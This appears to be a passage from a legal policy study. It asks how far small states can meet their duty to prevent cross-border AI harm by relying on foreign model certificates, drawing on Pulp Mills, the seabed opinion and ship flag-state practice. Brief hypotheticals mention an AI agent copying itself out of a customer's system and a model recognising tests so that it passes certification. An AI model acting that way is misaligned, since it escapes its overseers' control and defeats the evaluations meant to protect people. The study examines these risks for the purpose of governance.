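No court has ruled on whether a state can meet its duty to prevent harm from AI by accepting a foreign certificate. The closest rulings concern a pulp mill on the River Uruguay and mining on the deep seabed. In both, the judges let a state use standards written elsewhere but expected it to supervise the companies concerned. If courts applied that reasoning to AI, a low-capacity state could rely on a certifier's technical judgement, but the certificate alone would probably not fulfil its duty.

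### The argument that it does

In February 2005 Uruguay gave initial approval for the Finnish company Botnia to build a large pulp mill at Fray Bentos, on the river that forms the border with Argentina. The permit required Botnia to use the best available techniques set out in a European Commission document of December 2001, as the ICJ (2010) recorded in its Pulp Mills judgment. Uruguay is not in the EU, so it was giving legal force to one dated edition of a foreign text.

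Argentina sued, arguing among other things that the mill did not use the best techniques. Both governments treated the European document as the industry standard, and the Court found no evidence that the mill fell short of it. Argentina also failed to show that the mill's waste had exceeded the limits set by the two countries' river commission. The Court therefore could not conclude that Uruguay had broken its duty to prevent pollution. This is the best precedent for a state that wants to rely on somebody else's standard, because the judges treated compliance with a foreign document as good evidence of proper conduct.

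In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said that a state's full, good-faith compliance with the climate treaties "suggests" that it substantially meets its customary duty to prevent harm. A state outside those treaties may meet the duty by behaving as the members do. If it does not co-operate in that way, it bears the full burden of showing that its own policies are adequate. By analogy, a small state that followed a widely accepted AI standard would start from a stronger position than one that wrote its own. The Court also expects states to use readily available technology to deal with a risk, so a government that ignored a good foreign evaluation would be harder to defend than one that relied on it.

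A low-capacity state can also argue that its resources are limited. If nobody in the country can test a model, relying on a foreign institute's test may be the best it can do. Repeating the test badly would use up scarce staff time and produce a less reliable result.

Finally, the injured state has to prove its case. In Pulp Mills, the court found "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had acted without due diligence (quoted in Cariboni, 2010, *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*). Cariboni thought the ruling most clearly showed how weak the rules against polluting the shared river were. A government can thus win in court even when the rules are too weak to protect people downstream.

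### The argument that it does not

Besides citing a European document, Uruguay had its environment agency test the river, starting more than a year before the mill opened. The agency sampled 16 places independently of Botnia. Its measurements, with those of outside consultants, gave the Court most of the evidence it needed to clear Uruguay. On one day in January 2008, for example, chlorinated compounds in the mill's waste reached 13 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 6. The judges could compare that reading with the rest of the record, and they found no convincing evidence that it was more than an isolated episode.

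The agency had also dealt with a local problem that a general European document could not have covered. The river already carried too much phosphorus and nitrogen, which feed toxic algae. The agency estimated that the mill would add about as much of these as the untreated sewage of a city of 65,000 people. It accepted the extra waste only if Botnia compensated for it, and Botnia later agreed with the state water company on treating the town's sewage. The river commission had set no limit for phosphorus, so the Court judged the mill by Uruguay's own limits.

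In paragraph 197 of the judgment, the ICJ defined due diligence as adopting appropriate rules and enforcing them vigilantly, which includes monitoring private operators. Under paragraph 205, monitoring must continue throughout a project's life where necessary. An AI certificate issued before a model's release cannot provide this monitoring, however good the tests were, because the duty continues for as long as somebody runs the model and the certificate only describes the model on the day of the test.

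Uruguay did lose on one point. It had breached its procedural duties to co-operate with Argentina and the river commission while planning this mill and another, according to the ICJ's press release *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). The mill's good technology did not excuse the breach. A government that hosts risky AI would likewise have to warn and consult its neighbours itself, whatever certificates the operator held.

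The case is also a weaker precedent for AI because Argentina could hardly complain that the standards were too lenient. It belonged to the commission that set the river's limits, and it accepted the European document as the industry standard. A country whose hospital is hacked by an AI agent may never have accepted the certifier that the host state trusted, so it could argue that the certifier's tests were poor and that the host state should have known it.

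The European Court of Human Rights accepted an argument of that kind in 2011. Belgium had sent an Afghan asylum seeker back to Greece, which was responsible for his claim under EU rules, on the assumption that Greece would treat him properly. Published reports had already described serious failings in the Greek system. The court held that Belgium should have checked how Greece applied its law in practice instead of assuming that it complied. The same reasoning fits a state that keeps accepting certificates after newspapers have reported that the certifier missed a dangerous model, although the court was applying a human rights treaty and an AI certifier is not a foreign government.

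Aviation and medicines regulators are likewise responsible for decisions they base on foreign findings. The exception is a formal transfer of duties, as under Article 83 bis of the Chicago Convention, and no government has offered one for AI.

### Why a contract with the operator is not enough

Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, prompted the most detailed ruling on what a state with little expertise must do. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company needs a state sponsor and a contract with the International Seabed Authority to mine the deep seabed. Nauru sponsored a company in 2008, although it had neither the money nor the technology to do the mining itself. It then worried that an accident could cost it more than it had. At Nauru's suggestion, the Authority's council asked the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea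 (ITLOS) what a sponsoring state has to do.

The eleven judges were unanimous in ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), which covers the necessary measures in paragraphs 217 to 241.

The judges found that a sponsoring state cannot meet its obligations merely by signing a contract with the company, for three main reasons. The Convention calls for laws, regulations and administrative measures. Only the company could invoke the state's obligations under a contract. And contracts may be secret, so outsiders could not check whether the state had met its obligations.

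The judges said that a state may need administrative measures as well as laws to secure compliance, and that these measures can include mechanisms for "active supervision" of the company. The measures must stay in force for as long as the company's contract with the Authority does, and the state should keep them under review so that they meet current standards. The state must also make the company's obligations enforceable. It can choose the details, but must do so reasonably and in good faith.

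National environmental rules for seabed mining may be stricter than the Authority's but not weaker. The Convention sets this minimum in two places, one of which requires national laws on seabed pollution to be "no less effective" than the international rules. Sponsoring states therefore cannot attract business by offering weaker rules.

The opinion also gives some support to states that want to rely on others, since it allows a sponsoring state to co-ordinate its work with the Authority's to avoid needless duplication. Nauru did not have to repeat every technical review the Authority carried out, but it needed its own law and a way to make the company obey it.

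A state that takes these steps limits its liability. ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17* (2011), the official summary, explains that a sponsoring state is not liable for damage caused by the company's failures if it took all necessary and appropriate measures to secure compliance. If it did not, the injured party must still prove that the state's failure led to the damage. The state does not have to pay merely because the company has run out of money. Nauru could therefore limit its risk by legislating, and in 2015 it passed a seabed minerals law and set up an authority to apply it.

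### How far these rulings carry over to AI

In *From the Depths*, a study of the seabed opinion, French (2011) warned against extrapolating too broadly from it. Deep-sea mining has an international authority that writes binding rules, a formal system of sponsorship and a treaty that requires states to pass laws. AI has none of these, so whether each part of the two rulings applies to AI has to be judged separately.

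The requirement of vigilance carries over best. The river treaty in the Pulp Mills case required both states to follow the guidelines of international technical bodies. On a close reading, French thought the duty to keep up with such guidelines probably came from that treaty and not from custom. In 2025 the United Nations court removed much of this doubt, at least for climate harm, by tying both technical standards and vigilant enforcement to the customary duty. The seabed judges had drawn something similar from their treaty.

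A month later, the Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) treated both appropriate rules and their vigilant enforcement as part of general international law. The Institute is an association of scholars and judges whose resolutions are not binding, and this one covers only places such as the high seas and the atmosphere. One of its definitions would suit AI well because it counts a low probability of disastrous impacts as a risk that states must address.

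The judges' rejection of contracts should also carry over fairly well to AI. Only the first of their three reasons depends on the wording of the Convention. The other two, secrecy and the exclusion of outsiders, would be just as troubling in an agreement between a government and a data-centre company. French thought the preference for public regulation over private contracts was sound in many other situations.

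The minimum level of stringency carries over least to AI, because it comes from specific treaty clauses and no treaty sets a minimum test for AI models. A state must take current standards into account but may depart from them. Still, a government that chose the weakest available certifier because developers liked it would struggle to show that it had acted reasonably.

Low-capacity states have a better argument now than Nauru had in 2011. The seabed judges held that the general rules on sponsorship apply equally to developed and developing states, but said capability could affect how strictly a state must apply the precautionary approach. French criticised them for not mentioning a state's level of development when they explained due diligence itself. The 2025 opinion treats capability as a key factor, but not an exemption.

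All of these rulings concern the environment, and lawyers disagree about whether any similar duty covers harm from AI. The analysis below is therefore a forecast of how a court might reason if it accepted that the prevention duty applies to AI.

### One small country, four situations

Suppose a foreign institute starts issuing certificates of the kind that does not yet exist, and the law of the imaginary country from earlier, with its foreign-owned data centre and handful of officials, accepts them. Each certificate names the exact version of a model, the company that hosts it and the safeguards in force, and confirms that the model passed tests for loss-of-control behaviour.

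**Residents use a certified foreign model.** The developer runs the model on its own servers abroad, and residents use it over the internet. The certificate covers nearly all the technical questions. A court would probably expect little of the small country, because the developer's home state and the state hosting the servers have much more control over the model.

Due diligence would still require some action from a state that accepts a foreign certificate. An official has to check that local resellers are offering the certified version. If the institute withdraws the certificate, for example because an agent has copied itself out of a customer's system, someone in the ministry must read the notice and tell the resellers to stop. The certificate also does not cover what users do. A resident could use an obedient model to hack a hospital abroad, and the state would need an ordinary law against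 hacking and police who enforce it. Some residents will get around any ban, but due diligence does not require the state to stop them all.

**A local firm alters an open-weight model.** The firm downloads a certified model, trains it further to handle customers' accounts, removes some of its refusals and gives it access to email and payments. The certificate covers only the original model. Medicines regulators would no longer consider the two the same product. No foreign government has much reason to watch this firm, so the small country is the only one likely to act.

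The law should say that a certificate lapses when someone changes a model's parameters or removes its safeguards. Rewording an instruction should not void it, or every user would need a new certificate. A firm that makes a larger change and wants to sell the result would have to notify the ministry and describe the change. It would also have to pay for a new test by a competent laboratory if the original model was capable enough to be dangerous.

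Such tests can be expensive. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief for the Partnership on AI, Dias describes how evaluators adapted a single test of bias for India. Before they could begin testing, they checked the questions by hand, had people review them for local relevance, translated them into seven languages, verified the translations and developed new measures. If every small firm had to do this kind of work, most would ignore the rule, so the ministry should require it only for models that could do serious harm.

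The state's lack of experts would help it most in this situation. If a student alters a model on a home computer and tells nobody, a court could well accept that the government could not realistically have known. The court would be less forgiving if the firm had advertised its unrestricted agent on billboards in the capital.

**A foreign company runs AI agents in the local data centre.** This case is the closest of the four to the pulp mill, because a fixed site on the state's territory creates a risk for neighbouring states. The company may use a certified model, and the data centre's owner may hold a certificate for its management system. Neither certificate covers what the company tells its agents to do, which outside systems they can reach or how many copies are running.

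The state should assess the risk before it allows the site to open and keep monitoring afterwards. The International Court of Justice left the content of such assessments to each state. In its climate opinion, the court also accepted that general procedures covering many activities may be reasonable for some risks, though it said particularly significant projects should still be assessed separately. One questionnaire for all large data centres might therefore be enough to begin with. It could cover how the owner verifies customers' identities, what records it keeps and how quickly it can cut off a single customer. If the answers revealed a serious risk to other countries, the government would have to notify them.

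Governments often attract data centres with investment agreements. The seabed opinion suggests that a promise of safe operation in such an agreement is not enough by itself. The promise should also be in a law or a public licence that binds both the data centre's owner and the company renting the machines, with penalties for breaking it.

Seabed rules call on mining companies to guarantee that they have the money and the technical ability to obey an emergency order. A data centre could give the same guarantee by depositing money and holding an emergency drill. In the drill, an official with no knowledge of machine learning can name a customer and time how long the staff take to disconnect that customer's machines.

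If a company that builds frontier models moves its headquarters and research to the small country to escape home-state rules it finds too strict, its old certificates will cover only the models it has already released. The authority that used to supervise the company may also lose the power to demand its documents. The small country then has the equivalent of aviation's "state of design" role, which only a few governments are equipped to perform.

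Lack of capacity is a poor excuse here, because the state could have refused to license the work or licensed it on conditions. It could require the developer to submit each new model to a competent foreign institute before any use, including internal use, pay for the tests, and let the institute send its full reports directly to the ministry. If no institute agreed, the state should not license the work. The seabed judges feared that states would license work without such oversight when they warned against sponsoring states "of convenience".

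The developer's reason for moving to the state makes little legal difference. A company that moved for reasons unrelated to regulation would create the same risk and need the same supervision as one that moved for the light rules. But if officials had advertised those rules to attract the developer, the advertisement could be used as evidence against the state in court.

### The minimum a state must do itself

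No court has listed minimum functions for AI. The six below follow from the four situations and from what the judges required for mills and mines.

| Function | The least that would probably do | What others can help with |
|---|---|---|
| A law with power to suspend | Authority to stop a system, an operator or a data centre's customer on reasonable suspicion, with an appeal afterwards | Drafting a model law |
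| A responsible office | A named official and a deputy whom other governments can reach at any hour | Training and specialists on call |
| Knowledge of large computing sites | A register of owners, locations, computing capacity and the person who can switch the machines off | A common form and threshold |
| Incident reporting | A duty on operators and data centres to report serious incidents quickly | A shared reporting system and expert analysis |
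| Recorded reasons for trusting a certifier | A short public statement of what the certifier tests, who pays it and which uses its certificates cover | A joint study of certifiers |
| Grounds for withdrawing trust | A list of events that trigger a review or an immediate suspension | Monitoring certifiers and sending alerts |

The power to suspend comes first because the other powers achieve little without it. If an office receives an incident report but needs a new act of parliament to stop the agent, the report does not help it prevent harm. The law should let officials suspend an agent before they know the technical cause of an incident, as aviation authorities did when they grounded the 737 MAX.

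The responsible office can be an existing one. Deasey-Weinstein's *When the framework doesn't fit* reports that the government of the Cayman Islands, which have 89,000 people and no AI regulator, is looking to place AI oversight with bodies such as its financial regulator and its ombudsman, which already handle risk-based rules and cross-border compliance. Deasey-Weinstein, who leads the AI part of the territory's digital strategy, argues that a standalone regulator would make no sense on that scale, and that a small government can get every relevant decision-maker into one room.

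That seems right for banks that use AI, which a financial regulator already supervises. It fits a data centre full of coding agents less well, and a telecommunications or cybersecurity authority might be a better choice. Because the Cayman Islands are a British territory, the United Kingdom would answer to other countries for any breach, whereas an independent state of the same size would answer for itself.

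The register may be short or even empty, since only 33 countries host data centres capable of training or running AI, according to a study that Dias cites. This count probably leaves out many smaller installations, because open-weight models can run on modest equipment. But many low-capacity states could begin by requiring anyone planning a large site to register before it opens, and then ask electricity companies to report unusually large new customers.

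Recording the reasons for trusting a certifier costs almost nothing, and governments are likely to neglect it. The seabed judges required a state's choice of measures to be reasonable and not arbitrary, and a state will find that hard to show years later if nobody wrote the reasons down. A record could be as short as this:

> We accept certificates from Institute X for models that their developers host. X tests each named version, takes no money from developers and publishes its corrections. We do not accept its certificates for altered models. We will review this decision every six months.

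The same document should say when the ministry will suspend or review its acceptance of the institute's certificates. The ministry might suspend acceptance at once if the institute stops sending withdrawal notices, and review it if the institute misses a serious incident or another government stops accepting its certificates. Officials can recognise these events without understanding how the tests work. Listing them in advance also protects the ministry from pressure, because a developer has a weaker objection to a rule that existed before its product was in trouble.

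These functions would show that the country had a system, that somebody ran it and that the government could respond to a warning, but they would not make the country good at evaluating AI. A small team could probably manage all six while the country has few large sites and no developers. If a frontier developer arrived, the same team would no longer have enough expertise and would need the outside testing described above.

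### Sharing the work and finding help

Several small states could share most of the technical work. A regional team could study certifiers, read test reports, analyse incidents and keep a specialist on call for each member. The decision to suspend is harder to share, because someone with legal authority in the country has to give the order. Governments could grant that authority to a regional body by treaty, as six Eastern Caribbean states have done in aviation, but each would remain responsible for the result.

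Shared drafting has already worked for seabed mining. French reports that soon after the 2011 opinion, Australia, Bangladesh and Brazil were among the countries that supported Mexico's call for the Seabed Authority to develop model laws. The Pacific Community, a regional organisation, then helped its members prepare legislation on seabed minerals. A model AI law covering the six functions would be shorter than most mining codes, though each parliament would have to adapt it to its country's courts and penalties.

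Help with AI is patchier. The international testing network publishes free guidance and recommends free software. Dias recommends partnerships between richer and poorer countries, and among poorer ones, to share knowledge and pool resources. Dias also suggests starting with simpler work, such as checking how organisations manage AI. This would train local auditors at a reasonable cost, but the government would not learn from it whether a model might escape control.

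Informal contacts can fill some of the gap. Deasey-Weinstein is building a network that includes the leadership of AI Singapore, Malta's national AI co-ordinator and the Isle of Man's digital agency. Experts like these can explain what worked in their small jurisdictions. But they have no obligation to help in an emergency, so a state should try to turn its most useful contacts into written agreements.

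A UN resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an international scientific panel on AI. Deasey-Weinstein calls the Dialogue promising but in need of resources. In the climate opinion, the UN court treated the reports of the UN's climate panel as the best available science. If courts came to treat the AI panel's reports the same way, the reports would give small states free expertise but leave them fewer excuses for failing to prevent harm.

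The law of the sea obliges states to promote training and technology transfer for seabed mining, and the ITLOS judges said that developing states should receive the help they need. Nothing that exists for AI goes this far, so a state without AI experts can only ask for help. It should ask in writing and keep the replies. If it is refused, it can then argue that it used the means it had, which would be much harder to argue if it had never asked.

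## Does borrowing standards encourage free-riding and regulatory havens?

A small state may be sensible to rely on a foreign institute's tests, but new problems can arise when a hundred states do the same. They might all wait for someone else to pay for the testing. If they all trust one certifier, a single mistake by that certifier affects them all. A state might also copy good rules to attract AI companies and then never check whether those companies follow them. These problems have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

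### Who pays for the test?

Suppose that each of 100 states would gain $1 million from a thorough evaluation of a new model, and that the evaluation costs $10 million. (These figures and the certifiers' error rates below are invented for illustration.) Together the states would gain $100 million, ten times the cost. But a single state would have to spend $10 million to gain $1 million, so no state would pay for it alone. If all 100 split the bill, each would pay $100,000 and end up $900,000 better off.

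Splitting the cost of the test is difficult because a published result helps every state, including those that paid nothing. Regulatory free-riding means benefiting from other states' testing and enforcement without contributing. If only 20 states pay, each spends $500,000 and gains $500,000 net, while each of the other 80 gains the full $1 million. Every paying state would rather let others pay, but if too many drop out, nobody runs the test and everyone is worse off.

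The outcome changes if one of the 100 states is a large economy that values the evaluation at $15 million. It will pay the whole $10 million because it still ends up $5 million better off. The other 99 states then gain $99 million together, at almost no extra cost to the large state. If each of them bought the same test itself, they would waste $990 million. Reusing the result is therefore efficient, and a small ministry does nothing wrong by relying on it.

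The real situation is closer to this second case, since the members of the international testing network pay for their own institutes and anyone can read what the network publishes. But whoever pays chooses what to test. Suppose that adding ten languages to the evaluation would cost $2 million and be worth nothing to the large state but $100,000 to each of 40 small ones. The extra tests would be worth $4 million, twice their cost, yet no single state would gain enough to pay for them. The large state may also keep its results secret, or stop testing after a budget cut.

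That is a reason to organise some of the work internationally. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine policy areas and finds strong benefits from internationalising model evaluations, incident monitoring and the oversight of companies that rent out computing power, but lower or mixed benefits for data privacy. Two of its four criteria are how much states differ in their ability to govern AI and how easily companies can move to where the rules are lightest.

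A state takes nothing from others by reading their test reports. It free-rides in a harmful sense when it withholds what only it can provide, such as a report of an incident in a local data centre or an order to disconnect a dangerous customer. A ministry that receives warnings but never sends any is free-riding, even if it pays a membership fee.

### One mistake, a hundred states

Suppose that a certifier misses 5% of dangerous flaws. If all 100 states accept its certificates, a dangerous flaw has a 5% chance of exposing all of them at once. If each state had its own certifier with the same miss rate, and their errors were independent, the flaw would expose five states on average. Each state faces a 5% risk either way, but with separate certifiers, about 95 would find the flaw and could warn the other five, whereas if a single certifier missed it, nobody would know.

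This doesn't mean every state should have its own certifier. If each of 100 independent certifiers has a 5% chance of approving the flawed model, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. An agent running in one country can then attack computers in all the others. For harm that crosses borders, a single certifier used by all states would be safer than 100 that don't share their findings.

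States could instead accept a model only after two certifiers had passed it. If each misses 5% of flaws and their errors are independent, both will miss 5% × 5% = 0.25% of flaws. But certifiers that use the same public tests and the same documents from the developer tend to miss the same flaws. If the second certifier misses 60% of the flaws that the first one missed, the combined miss rate is 5% × 60% = 3%. If it misses all of them, the second check adds nothing. This is roughly what happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, when several governments relied on Boeing's own assessment.

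Independence also affects whether the second check is worth buying. Suppose it costs another $10 million, or $100,000 per state, and one model in ten has a dangerous flaw. If the certifiers' errors are independent, the second check lowers each state's risk from 0.5% to 0.025% per model, so it pays for itself if exposure to a flawed model would cost a state more than about $21 million. If the second certifier misses 60% of the flawed models the first one missed, the break-even figure rises to $50 million.

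A ministry cannot measure this overlap, but it can ask both certifiers which tests they ran and whether either relied on the developer's own results. Even fully independent certifiers could make the same error if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves well in both sets of tests. A second certifier will also reject some safe models, so states should require a second certification only for models that could do serious harm.

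### Ships and their flags

Some states have long attracted shipping business through open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships. Every merchant ship flies the flag of the state that registers it, and that flag state must make sure the ship meets international safety rules. Critics call open registries flags of convenience because some owners choose them to avoid taxes, labour rules or strict inspections.

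The largest ship registries belong to small or poor countries. At the start of 2026, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together had about 1.1 billion of the world fleet's 2.5 billion deadweight tonnes (a measure of carrying capacity) on their registries, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* counts the ten largest open registries.

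The Marshall Islands has about 40,000 people and could not survey such a fleet with its own officials. Flag states therefore delegate much of the work to classification societies, private bodies with expertise in how ships are built and maintained. According to De Bruyne's *Tort Law and the Regulation of Classification Societies*, these societies certify for commercial purposes that a ship meets their own technical rules, and they also apply international safety standards on behalf of flag states. The shipowner usually pays for both services and can switch to another society. A low-capacity state that accepted certificates from an evaluator hired by the developer would be in much the same position as these flag states.

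### The Erika and the Prestige

On 12 December 1999 the tanker Erika broke in two off Brittany and polluted about 400 kilometres of coast. The ship was registered in Malta, which had delegated the ship's certification to the Italian classification society RINA. The *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika*, by CPEM, the French commission that investigated the accident, found that two Liberian companies controlled the Maltese company that owned the ship. The commission could not establish with certainty who was behind them. In 24 years the ship had sailed under eight names and three flags, and four classification societies had certified it.

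The commission traced the sinking to a structural failure in a corroded ballast tank. Port inspectors had boarded the Erika eight times since April 1996, and oil companies had inspected it seven times in its last 13 months. None of these fifteen inspections thoroughly examined the ship's internal structure, so together they gave hardly more protection than one. They were limited mainly because the ship was usually loading or unloading at the time. The oil companies' reports relied on what the ship's captains said about the ballast tanks.

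One of those inspections made the ship look safer than it was. Norwegian officials had asked for the Erika to be given priority for inspection. In May 1999 inspectors in Sardinia recorded an extended inspection, but they had examined only the certificates. They found nothing wrong, and the Erika lost its priority.

RINA's surveyors did enter the tanks. Less than three weeks before the sinking, they called for new measurements of the steel in the tank that later failed, but they let the ship keep sailing. RINA had also warned Malta about the company that managed the ship. In August 1999 it found serious failings in the company's safety management and recommended that Malta suspend the company's safety certificate. Malta did not do so, and CPEM thought that events might have turned out differently if it had. An official with no training in naval architecture could have read RINA's letter and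 suspended the certificate.

In November 2002 the tanker Prestige suffered structural damage off north-west Spain and spilled 64,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The ship had a Bahamian flag, a Liberian owner, a Greek manager and an American classification society, the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), according to *Prestige* by Cedre, a French organisation that specialises in water pollution. The Prestige is weaker evidence of poor supervision than the Erika, because investigators could not establish why its hull first gave way and ABS had supervised extensive repairs 18 months earlier.

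Courts later held the certifiers to account. According to UNEP, the UN's environment programme, France's Court of Cassation found RINA criminally and civilly liable for the Erika disaster, along with the ship's owner, manager and charterer. An appeal court in Bordeaux rejected ABS's claim to immunity over the Prestige, according to a case summary from CMI, an association of maritime lawyers. Agence Europe's *Italian companies which certified a sinking Panamanian vessel may be brought to justice* reports a similar ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on certifiers acting for a flag state outside the EU.

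De Bruyne argues that the risk of being sued can make certificates more accurate. A state that accepts AI certificates could apply this by denying certifiers immunity in its law. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and victims may wait a long time for compensation. The French ruling on the Erika came in 2012, nearly 13 years after the ship sank.

### Which flags do inspectors detain?

Under port state control, governments inspect foreign ships that visit their ports and detain unsafe ones until the owners repair them. European countries and Canada co-ordinate this work through an agreement called the Paris MoU. They carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, and 688 of them (4.18%) led to detention, according to the Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026).

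| Flag | Inspections, 2025 | Detentions, 2025 | Detention rate | Paris MoU list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands (UK) | 96 | 0 | 0% | White |
| Malta | 1,225 | 33 | 2.7% | White |
| Germany | 141 | 4 | 2.8% | White |
| Bahamas | 512 | 16 | 3.1% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 1,657 | 55 | 3.3% | White |
| Greece | 168 | 6 | 3.6% | White |
| Liberia | 2,221 | 105 | 4.7% | White |
| Panama | 1,891 | 103 | 5.4% | White |
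| Palau | 146 | 21 | 14.4% | Black |
| Comoros | 89 | 21 | 23.6% | Black |
| Tanzania | 85 | 24 | 28.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 35 | 12 | 34.3% | Black |

The white, grey and black lists use three years of results and a benchmark detention rate of 7%, with an allowance for chance. A flag with N inspections goes on the black list if its detentions exceed 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N). Palau had 60 detentions in 517 inspections from 2023 to 2025, above its limit of 46.

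Port inspectors apply the same international conventions to ships of every flag, so differences in the written rules can't explain why detention rates range from 0% to 34%. The main divide isn't between open registries and traditional maritime nations either. Malta, the Erika's flag state, has almost the same detention rate as Germany, and the Marshall Islands' rate is slightly lower than Greece's. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registries each had at most one negative mark on 19 criteria. The table comes from the International Chamber of Shipping, an industry body, but the Paris MoU's figures support the same conclusion.

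Shipowners have not abandoned the registries that perform well, either. In its latest comparison, ISL found that Malta's fleet had grown by 7.6% and Liberia's by 6.1%, while Panama's had shrunk by 3.9%. Many owners probably want low taxes and quick service more than weak inspections. In *On the Safety of the Seaborne Oil Trade* (2000), its response to the Erika disaster, the European Commission said that most European-controlled ships under foreign flags had moved to those flags for tax reasons.

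A registry can also recover from poor results. The Maritime Executive credits Panama's return to the white list to stricter screening of new ships, better inspections by the flag state and a focus on risky vessels before they reach Paris MoU ports. That focus could improve Panama's score without making its ships safer elsewhere. RINA and ABS, the two certifiers in the tanker disasters, now do well too. From 2023 to 2025, the Paris MoU held RINA partly responsible for 25 detentions in 6,878 inspections and ABS for 5 in 6,270, which puts both in its highest category. Lawsuits, stricter European rules and published rankings may all have contributed, but we can't tell from these figures how much each one mattered.

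These detention rates come from ships that inspectors chose partly because they looked risky, so they don't describe each flag's whole fleet. They also leave out ships that never call at a port in the region. The Paris MoU warns that possibly substandard ships pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping, so its inspectors can't check them. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports that more ships are also using fraudulent registrations. Partly for this reason, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, is preparing non-binding guidelines on ship registration, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025).

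### Could AI have flags of convenience?

The ITLOS judges considered this danger in their seabed mining opinion when they refused to hold developing countries to a lower standard. They reasoned that companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries in poorer ones in the hope of lighter regulation. In paragraph 159, they warned that the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience" would put the uniform application of the highest environmental standards at risk.

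In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) predicts the same for AI. He imagines a firm that wants to flood a neighbouring country's election with false stories. A holding company in Bermuda uses a data centre in Brazil to run a model licensed from Ireland, and sends the profits to Guernsey. He argues that if owners can escape regulation with ships, which are huge and easy to track, they will do so even more easily with software.

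Nussbaum is probably right about small operators, who can copy an open-weight model to another country in minutes. He is less convincing about frontier developers, who need large data centres, specialist staff and paying customers in rich countries. Shipping is also a less discouraging example than he suggests, because ships in the large open registries are now detained at rates close to those of traditional maritime nations.

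A company can also influence a regulator without moving offshore. ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, argues that countries compete for AI investment and companies play them off against one another. It claims that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so prevented it from enforcing EU law. If that is correct, a state can have some of the world's strictest privacy rules and still be a regulatory haven, attracting business by supervising it less strictly than other states do.

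Some people welcome such competition. Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI—Or a Roadblock?* proposes "flags of convenience" for AI innovation and argues that regulation protects established companies, while competition brings better service and lower prices. Competition works reasonably well when the people who choose a product also suffer if it is bad, as when a customer who dislikes one restaurant can go to another. But a hospital attacked by an agent from abroad did not choose the agent, its developer or the state that hosts it.

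Borrowed standards can make a regulatory haven harder to recognise. A government can copy California's frontier AI law and require ISO/IEC 42001 certificates within a few months, and its laws will then look as strong as any other country's, even if it doesn't enforce them. Outsiders would learn more by asking how often its officials have inspected a data centre and what they did after the last warning about a company.

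### Fees and shared staff

Fees address the shortage of testing most directly. Equal shares would be unfair, because $100,000 is a far greater burden for Nauru than for Germany. If the five richest of the 100 states paid $1 million each, the other 95 would owe about $53,000 each, and the poorest could pay less or nothing. Cutting off states that do not pay would be a mistake, because a state that receives no warnings is more likely to host an agent that attacks its neighbours, including those that paid.

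Developers could also pay, as shipowners pay classification societies, but they should not choose the evaluator. They could pay into a common fund that assigns an evaluator to each model. If developers keep the right to choose, governments could borrow another of the European Commission's proposals from 2000. When a ship changed classification society, the old society would have to send the ship's complete history to the new one. A similar rule for AI would prevent developers from hiding a bad report from a new evaluator.

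Sharing staff would help poorer states contribute. A country that cannot afford a fee could send an official to a testing institute for a year, for example to help with a language its staff do not speak. The official might notice mistakes that the institute's own staff overlook, and would come home able to read a test report critically, though a private company might soon offer them a better salary. But more expertise does little if a government does not want to act, as was the case with Malta in 1999.

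### Inspections where people use the system

The best remedy for weak flag states has been inspection by other governments. In 2000 the European Commission complained that the IMO had no proper way to check how governments applied its rules. Port inspectors partly filled this gap because they did not have to wait for the flag state to act. They also share their results, so a ship with a bad record in one port is likely to get more scrutiny in the next.

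Governments could do something similar for AI. A country whose residents use a foreign AI service could ask which model version is running, compare it with the certificate, try a few standard tasks and look at incident records. Low-capacity states could check the documents, and better-equipped states could run the tests and share the results in a database. The database should show results by developer, certifier and host state, much as the Paris MoU publishes them by ship, classification society and flag. The Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* describes a further step, publishing lists of shipping companies that perform well or badly. An AI developer could not get off a similar list by moving to another state.

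States can free-ride on inspections too. The European Commission feared "ports of convenience", where governments inspect too few ships, and found that some EU members were not meeting their targets. A state might likewise go easy on an AI company that employs many local people. A short inspection can also give false reassurance, as in Sardinia. A small country might host only one AI company, which would make the country's record hard to judge. Niue's ships, for example, had only seven Paris MoU inspections in three years, too few for Niue to be placed on any list.

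### Conditions on market access

Inspectors need a penalty that matters to the company. Paris MoU members can refuse a ship entry to their ports, usually after repeated detentions, and they did so 45 times from 2023 to 2025. Regulators in large AI markets could similarly suspend a service after repeated serious failures. They could also require more testing of models from states that do not supervise their developers, or make market access depend on an outside audit of the host state's supervision.

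This would put pressure on a developer that wants European or American customers. It could also shut out companies based in poor countries for reasons of trade more than safety. Governments should therefore publish the grounds for a suspension in advance, say what a company or host state must do to have it lifted, and apply the same test to their own companies.

Governments cannot influence a company by restricting access to their markets if it does not need customers there. A criminal group that rents machines in a lightly supervised data centre has no service for them to suspend, just as port inspectors cannot detain a tanker that never calls at their port. Other governments could still put pressure on the data centre's owner, who may have lawful customers abroad or depend on imported chips, but only the host state can order the machines switched off.

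## Could an international body audit states' AI oversight?

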